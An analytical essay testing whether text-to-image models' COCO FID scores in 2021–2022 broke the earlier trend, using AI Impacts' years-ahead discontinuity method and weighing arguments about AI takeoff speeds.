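Unlike FID, these tests don't measure whether a model's images are as varied as real photographs. Models can also be tuned to score well on them, as they can with FID. The smaller UNIFIED's GenEval score rose from 0.471 to 0.849 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 59,000 images. Fine-tuning on COCO had improved CogView2's FID similarly quickly, without improving its images.

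UNIFIED's score of 18.74 in 2026 is about the level of 2021, and worse than the 14.10 that Parti's smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored in 2022. But UNIFIED is a small research model trained on data that looked little like COCO. Larger recent models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, can also score worse than models from 2022. Later scores therefore can't show whether the rapid gains of 2021 and 2022 continued, because few developers were still trying to lower FID and the changes that people liked could raise it.

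## Do the 2021–2022 scores break the earlier trend?

Whether the 2021–2022 scores break the earlier trend depends on which models are compared. Among COCO-trained models, XMC-GAN (January 2021) reached its score roughly two to five years earlier than expected from the previous rate of improvement. Among zero-shot models, GLIDE (December 2021) reached its score nearly 30 years early, but that estimate deserves little weight because it is based on nine months of almost equal scores. When both groups are combined, the best score to date fell by about 17% a year from XMC-GAN to Imagen, the same rate as before XMC-GAN.

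### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. Its researchers spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology, in trends as different as bridge spans and the power of explosives. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure:

1. List the best value of the metric that anyone had reached by each date.
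2. Decide whether the past trend looks linear or exponential, and compute its average rate between an early point and the last one before the jump.
3. Work out how many years that rate would have needed to produce the new step.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrives compared with the earlier trend. If a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600, and a new machine reached 800 five years later, the 200-unit gain would equal 100 years of progress, so the machine would be 95 years early. A jump of at least ten years counts as a substantial discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years counts as a large one. Measuring a jump requires at least two earlier data points. A researcher also judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from a well-established trend rather than a sparse or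 noisy one.

For a score that falls by a steady percentage each year, the calculation is

years ahead = ln(F_last / F_new) / r − t, with r = ln(F_first / F_last) / T

Here F_first and F_last are the first and last scores of the earlier trend, T is the time between them in years, F_new is the new score, and t is the time from F_last to F_new.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, which the group chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, but neither of the two AI trends did. The last substantial update was in April 2020, before DALL-E, so the investigation has no entry for text-to-image models and the calculations below are new.

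AI Impacts studies these jumps because people disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, will arrive in one. If it does, one company or country could gain a decisive lead before others have time to react. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls such a jump unlikely, mainly because jumps are rare in technology generally. But the group would raise its estimate if recent AI progress included a substantial discontinuity on a metric that people were already working to improve. COCO FID is such a metric, since several groups had competed on it for years.

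The answer also affects what people should do now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, someone who expects a slow transition should put less effort into getting every technical detail right in advance and more into building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

### XMC-GAN against the earlier COCO-trained models

AttnGAN scored an FID of 35.49 in November 2017. If DF-GAN's 21.42 is dated to its first paper, in August 2020, FID fell by about 17% a year over those 2.75 years (ln(35.49/21.42) / 2.75 = 0.184). XMC-GAN then lowered it from 21.42 to 9.33 in five months. At the earlier rate, that would have taken 4.5 years (ln(21.42/9.33) / 0.184), so XMC-GAN was 4.1 years ahead of the trend.

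Starting from StackGAN instead raises the earlier rate to 29% a year and cuts the lead to 2.0 years. The rate is higher because FID halved in the eleven months between StackGAN and AttnGAN and then improved much more slowly. The slower rate is the better guide to what a researcher in 2020 should have expected. When a trend changes speed, AI Impacts similarly measures from the change onwards.

DF-GAN's 21.42 is a poor endpoint for the earlier trend, however, because it probably appeared some months after XMC-GAN. Without it, the record before XMC-GAN is OP-GAN's 24.70 from October 2019.

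| Earlier trend | Fall per year | Years of progress in XMC-GAN's step | Years that passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN (35.49) to DF-GAN (21.42) | 17% | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| StackGAN (74.05) to DF-GAN (21.42) | 29% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| AttnGAN (35.49) to OP-GAN (24.70) | 17% | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| StackGAN (74.05) to OP-GAN (24.70) | 32% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AttnGAN (33.10) to OP-GAN (24.70) | 14% | 6.4 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

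The last row has the cleanest baseline, because Hinz and colleagues scored both models the same way, but XMC-GAN's 9.33 still comes from different code. The TensorFlow scores come closest to a comparison using one kind of code. They are 29.53 for AttnGAN, 24.24 for DM-GAN (April 2019) and 11.93 for the smaller XMC-GAN, which puts even the smaller model 3.3 years ahead of the earlier trend.

A lead of two to five years is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold was almost out of reach. If FID had been falling 17% a year, XMC-GAN would have needed a score of about 3.2 to be ten years early, close to the 2.47 that Gafni and colleagues measured for real photographs. At 29% a year, it would have needed 0.6, which is better than real photographs. Ten years is a sensible threshold for bridges and ships, whose records go back centuries and have no nearby limit, but a harsh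 one for a metric that was four years old and had a floor.

The closest precedent is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the scale, and so doesn't count it as a substantial discontinuity. The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, which left the shape of that trend "entirely ambiguous". XMC-GAN's lead is about the same size, and the trend before it is only a little better established.

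### Why GLIDE's 30 years mean so little

Before GLIDE, the main zero-shot FID scores were about 27.5 for DALL-E in February 2021, 27.1 for CogView in May and 26.94 for LAFITE in November, a fall of about 2.7% a year. At that rate, going from 26.94 to GLIDE's 12.24 would have taken 28.8 years. GLIDE came a month after LAFITE, so it reached that score 28.7 years ahead of the trend.

The estimate of GLIDE's lead is unreliable because it divides by the slope of the earlier trend, which rests on a difference of only 0.56 points. DALL-E's score is also only a reading from a chart. If the score is 28.0, the rounded figure in OpenAI's own later table, GLIDE's lead drops to 15 years. If it is 27.0, the lead rises to 266 years. At 26.9, the earlier trend would slope slightly upwards and the method would give no answer.

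Leaving out LAFITE gives 13 years. There is a case for leaving it out, because the zero-shot version was trained on so little data that its score is weak evidence of what the field could do in November 2021. The flat stretch mostly reflects which groups happened to publish and what budgets they had.

It is more reasonable to assume that zero-shot models would otherwise have improved at about the same rate as the COCO-trained models. At 17% a year, GLIDE was 4.2 years early, and at 29% it was 2.2 years early. That is about the same as XMC-GAN's lead. But zero-shot scoring was new, and a new field often has easy gains left, so the true lead could well be smaller.

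There is no further sign of a jump after GLIDE. The best zero-shot FID fell by 57% a year from DALL-E to DALL-E 2, and Imagen reached its score about four months earlier than expected at that rate.

### One line through both protocols

FID fell from XMC-GAN's 9.33 to Imagen's 7.27 in 16 months, or 17.1% a year, compared with 16.8% a year from AttnGAN to DF-GAN. The table tracks the best score to date across both protocols and compares each record with the 16.8% rate.

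| New record | Date | FID | Years of progress | Years that passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | 9.33 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| LAFITE, COCO-trained | November 2021 | 8.12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Make-A-Scene, COCO in its training data | March 2022 | 7.55 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Imagen, zero-shot | May 2022 | 7.27 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Parti, fine-tuned on COCO | June 2022 | 3.22 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

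Between XMC-GAN and Imagen, every record came within about a month of the date implied by the earlier rate. That close match is partly luck. Imagen came seven months later than the date implied by the 29% rate from StackGAN.

Parti's fine-tuned score, in the last row, more than halved the record, but a chart that uses its zero-shot score of 7.23 shows no jump in June 2022. The longer trend from AttnGAN to Imagen, a fall of 30% a year, is steeper than the earlier one because it includes XMC-GAN, and fine-tuned Parti was 2.2 years ahead of it. Against either trend, fine-tuned Parti stands out about as much as XMC-GAN does. Fine-tuning on COCO lowers FID largely by teaching a model COCO's look, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects better image quality.

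Leaving XMC-GAN out of a chart can also make the trend appear to break in the wrong place. If the chart goes from DF-GAN (21.42, August 2020) straight to GLIDE (12.24, December 2021) and Imagen (7.27, May 2022), FID seems to fall by 46% a year after 2020, nearly three times the earlier rate. GLIDE then looks 1.7 years ahead of the earlier trend, and Imagen 4.1 years ahead. A reader would naturally attribute the break to diffusion models.

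But the jump on this chart came from XMC-GAN, a GAN trained on 80,000 photographs, which was already 4.1 years ahead of the earlier trend. Imagen had the same lead, so it only kept pace with the old rate after XMC-GAN. GLIDE's score was worse than the one XMC-GAN had reached eleven months earlier.

This mistake is easy to make because many papers left out XMC-GAN, so much of the field still saw slow progress in 2021. OpenAI compared DALL-E with three older GANs. In September 2021, *FA-GAN* presented a new COCO-trained GAN with an FID of 24.58 as far ahead of the state of the art, eight months after XMC-GAN had scored 9.33.

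### Testing the choices

The calculations so far assume that FID falls by a constant percentage. The table repeats them under other assumptions. The first two columns give XMC-GAN's lead over DF-GAN's 21.42, with the earlier rate measured from AttnGAN or from StackGAN. The third gives Imagen's lead, counting time from XMC-GAN and using the rate from AttnGAN to DF-GAN.

| Scale | XMC-GAN, rate from AttnGAN | XMC-GAN, rate from StackGAN | Imagen after XMC-GAN |
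|---|---|---|---|
| FID itself | 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Square root of FID | 2.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Logarithm of FID | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Reciprocal, 1/FID | 8.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Logarithm of the distance above 2.47 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Logarithm of the distance above 6.09 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The linear scale is hard to defend because a straight line through AttnGAN and DF-GAN would reach an FID of zero in the autumn of 2024, and real photographs don't score zero. The reciprocal makes sense for an error rate, where it is the number of images a system labels per mistake, but 1/FID isn't a count of anything. FID is a squared distance, so its square root is just as natural a measure. A clear advantage of the logarithmic scale is that both measures give the same answer on it, whereas they give different answers on a linear scale.

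The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matters here, and no experiment can settle it. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a forum post whose writer disclaims any real background in benchmarking, argues that speed-ups and slopes on a benchmark chart mean nothing unless the scores have natural units. FID has units only in the sense that the Inception network's features do. A fall from 70 to 35 and a fall from 14 to 7 are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, but nobody knows whether they are equal amounts of progress. The objection is a good one, though it doesn't weaken every result equally. XMC-GAN is ahead of trend on all six scales, while Imagen is ahead on some and behind on others.

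Measuring scores from the FID of real photographs changes the result little if that floor is 2.47. If the floor is 6.09, Imagen arrives 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend, because its 7.27 is only 1.18 points above the floor, while XMC-GAN's 9.33 is 3.24 points above it. This is the best numerical case for a break on the mixed chart, but it is shaky. Fine-tuned Parti scored below 6.09 under a different protocol, and near the floor, a half-point shift in FID from different code could move the estimate by more than a year.

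Dating a new score one month later shortens its lead over the earlier trend by a month. Irpan (2022), in *generative modeling*, estimates that a model has usually existed for at least a month before its paper appears, and often for longer. Delays of that size hardly matter when the lead is four years. Dating errors matter more when they change the order of the scores. DF-GAN's 19.32 comes from a revision that already lists XMC-GAN, so a chart that dates it to August 2020 would make the trend before XMC-GAN look faster than it could have looked at the time.

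The conflicting scores for the older GANs affect the result most, because they determine the earlier rate of improvement. Each row below calculates the earlier trend from one group's scores, with XMC-GAN's FID fixed at 9.33.

| Source of the earlier scores | Trend | Fall per year | XMC-GAN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FA-GAN*, with the usual AttnGAN score | AttnGAN 35.49 to DF-GAN 28.92 | 7% | 14.8 years |
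| Li and colleagues | AttnGAN 28.76 to Obj-GAN 25.64 | 9% | 9.1 years |
| Ramesh and colleagues | AttnGAN 35.2 to DF-GAN 26.0 | 10% | 8.9 years |
| Ramesh and colleagues | AttnGAN 35.2 to DM-GAN 26.0 | 19% | 3.0 years |

Using the trend in the first row, XMC-GAN would be more than ten years ahead and count as a substantial discontinuity. But that row is weak because its 28.92 is probably from an early version of DF-GAN, and its trend ignores Obj-GAN and OP-GAN, which had reported better scores in 2019. Most of the long leads come from baselines like this one, which show little progress over two or three years.

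The last two rows show how fragile the method is. Both use the same group's scores, in which DF-GAN and DM-GAN tie at about 26.0, but they treat the tie differently. If the tie counts as a new record for DF-GAN, progress looks slow and XMC-GAN comes 8.9 years early. If the record stays with DM-GAN, which is 16 months older, XMC-GAN comes 3.0 years early.

The estimates therefore range from under one year to almost 15, wide enough for a motivated analyst to support nearly any answer. Those that use a logarithmic scale and the best scores available by 2020 are mostly between two and five years. XMC-GAN was very probably ahead of trend, but AI Impacts would probably not call the jump robust, because reasonable readings of the data give earlier rates from 7% to 32% a year.

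### The case for a break

People who saw the 2022 models often felt that image generation had improved suddenly. In October 2022, Irpan called the change pretty discontinuous and gave diffusion most of the credit. Irpan argued that earlier gains had come from better GANs, while diffusion was a new way of setting up the problem that researchers had barely begun to apply elsewhere. Irpan guessed that the technology was about a third of the way up its growth curve and had at least two years of obvious improvements ahead.

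COCO FID is badly suited to showing such a change. XMC-GAN was trained on photographs of everyday scenes and could generate little else. DALL-E and its successors could attempt paintings, cartoons and scenes that no photograph shows, and their developers tested them on COCO without training them on it. A chart of the best COCO scores therefore compares a specialized model with general ones on the kind of image the specialized model was trained to produce. The 0.28-point gap between Imagen and Make-A-Scene understates how surprising it is that the general models had caught up by May 2022.

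AI Impacts' method has no good way to count this kind of gain. The first system that can do something new is always infinitely far ahead on a metric that used to be zero, so the group sets such cases aside. It argues that if the new ability is important, some older and broader metric should also jump. For images, the obvious broader metric is which pictures people prefer.

Human raters saw a large change. For about nine captions in ten, they found DALL-E's images more realistic than DF-GAN's, and zero-shot Parti's more realistic than XMC-GAN's, although the FID scores in each pair differed by no more than about two points. In CogView's human study, raters ranked the three GANs first so rarely that almost three years of progress among them looked very small next to the gap between any of them and CogView, which was trained on 30 million text-image pairs.

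These votes show that FID didn't capture a big improvement, but not how many years of earlier progress that improvement equals. First-place shares don't show how far apart the other models were, and nobody ran the same vote every year from 2017, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. People had also strongly preferred XMC-GAN to its predecessors in early 2021, so there may have been two big steps, or several smaller ones that each look decisive in a head-to-head vote.

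Astral Codex Ten reports a more general objection from Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects abrupt progress. He argues that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know which metric to plot, even if it didn't look gradual beforehand. This objection could apply to the mixed COCO chart. In February 2021, with XMC-GAN at 9.33 and DALL-E at about 27.5, a forecaster could have extended the line of best scores and predicted Imagen's FID almost exactly. But the forecaster could not have told from the line that the score would come from a model that had never trained on COCO and could also draw pictures quite unlike COCO's photographs.

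### The case against

Zero-shot models using web-scale data, diffusion or both barely lowered the best FID to date. DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 set no overall record, while Imagen set one by 0.28 points and zero-shot Parti by 0.04. If web-scale data and diffusion had caused a break in FID, the record should have dropped sharply when they appeared. The two large drops came from XMC-GAN, which used neither, and fine-tuned Parti, which used web-scale data but not diffusion.

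A later revision of *DF-GAN* (2020) gives a reason to discount even XMC-GAN. It separates XMC-GAN from the older GANs because XMC-GAN uses two networks trained on outside data, BERT and VGG-19, and it lists 166 million parameters for XMC-GAN against 19 million for DF-GAN. The trend would look smoother if we compared only models with similar resources. This argument has some merit for small laboratories, but in the ablations by Zhang and colleagues, most of XMC-GAN's gain comes from the contrastive losses, and a method that makes good use of outside knowledge is still progress.

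A second argument draws on how new technologies usually replace old ones. The new approach often starts out worse but improves faster, so it catches up and passes the old one. The best score hardly jumps at that point, but it improves faster afterwards. The zero-shot models fit this pattern closely. DALL-E was about 18 points behind the best COCO-trained model in February 2021, GLIDE was about 4 behind in December, and Imagen was level five months later.

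Whether a new technology causes a jump when it overtakes an old one depends on how good it must be to compete at all. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic record until they had the range to cross the ocean, so all the earlier gains showed up at once. Text-to-image models face no such barrier on COCO. Anyone can generate 30,000 images and compute an FID, however bad the images are, so zero-shot models had published results while they still scored worse than models trained on COCO.

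Grace also describes high-temperature superconductors, where a new class of material brought both a jump and a faster rate of progress. According to AI Impacts, the record temperature had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. On COCO, the best zero-shot score fell 57% a year, then stopped falling when it neared the scores of real photographs and had no room to continue at that rate. It is fair to argue that this limit hid a break in the trend. But the faster rate lasted 15 months, and it may have been the ordinary result of a new kind of model catching up with an old one.

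Progress was also spread over several groups. Gradual progress can be fast, so speed alone isn't evidence of a jump. One project would have to pull far ahead of the rest. For example, GAN-generated faces went from crude black-and-white pictures in 2014 to near-photographs in 2018 through many papers that each improved a little on the last. In 2022, Imagen came out a month after DALL-E 2, and Parti a month after Imagen. Irpan finds the jump discontinuous, but says several teams developed such systems at the same time, as is common in machine learning. People judged DALL-E 2 and GLIDE to be about equally realistic.

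The blogger Scott Alexander drew a similar lesson from a June 2022 bet that by 2025 an AI model would correctly draw at least three of five awkward scenes, given ten tries at each. One scene was an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. That September, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) claimed a win based on pictures from Imagen, and took this as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough to achieve it.

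The example is weaker because people disputed the first result, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* revisits the question. Google had also published Imagen in May 2022, before the two sides made the bet, so the three months mostly reflect how long it took to get someone to run the prompts. The bet is better evidence that forecasters were out of date than that progress was smooth or sudden.

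### Do researchers' incentives smooth the curve?

Benchmark records may improve smoothly because of researchers' incentives rather than because methods improve smoothly. A paper needs to beat the previous best result to get attention, so a team with a powerful new technique has little reason to keep tuning once it is ahead. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, made training much easier, and removing it from many later networks would badly hurt them. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error, measured over five guesses per image, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. If this explanation is right, it is risky to infer from smooth benchmark curves that AI progress will also be smooth where the incentives differ.

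Parts of the COCO series fit that account. Imagen and zero-shot Parti each narrowly beat the previous best score. But models of similar strength that were all approaching the floor could produce the same scores, and nothing in the papers suggests that anyone stopped early. GLIDE and Imagen were tuned to the guidance weight that gave the lowest FID, and Parti was fine-tuned to 3.22 when 7.23 was already a record. XMC-GAN beat the previous best by 62%, so researchers seem to have taken large leads when they could.

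Whatever the details, people who expect gradual progress can argue that by the time AGI is close, many people will be working hard for small gains on whatever measure matters most. The incentives that make progress on a benchmark smooth would apply there too, so a smooth benchmark would be a fair model of what to expect. Others can reply that incentives produce small gains between discoveries but can't prevent a discovery from being large, and that simple ideas with big effects sometimes turn up late. Classifier-free guidance, which came years after the first diffusion models, may be an example.

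The third reply, that benchmarks eventually stop tracking progress, applies to COCO more directly. ImageNet tracked progress in neural networks well for a few years, until most of the progress moved to things it didn't measure. COCO FID reached that stage in 2022, when the best models scored within a few points of real photographs but people could still easily tell a better model from a worse one. The even spacing of the records from LAFITE to Imagen is weak evidence for either view, because scores would approach a floor smoothly whether the models were improving steadily or in leaps.
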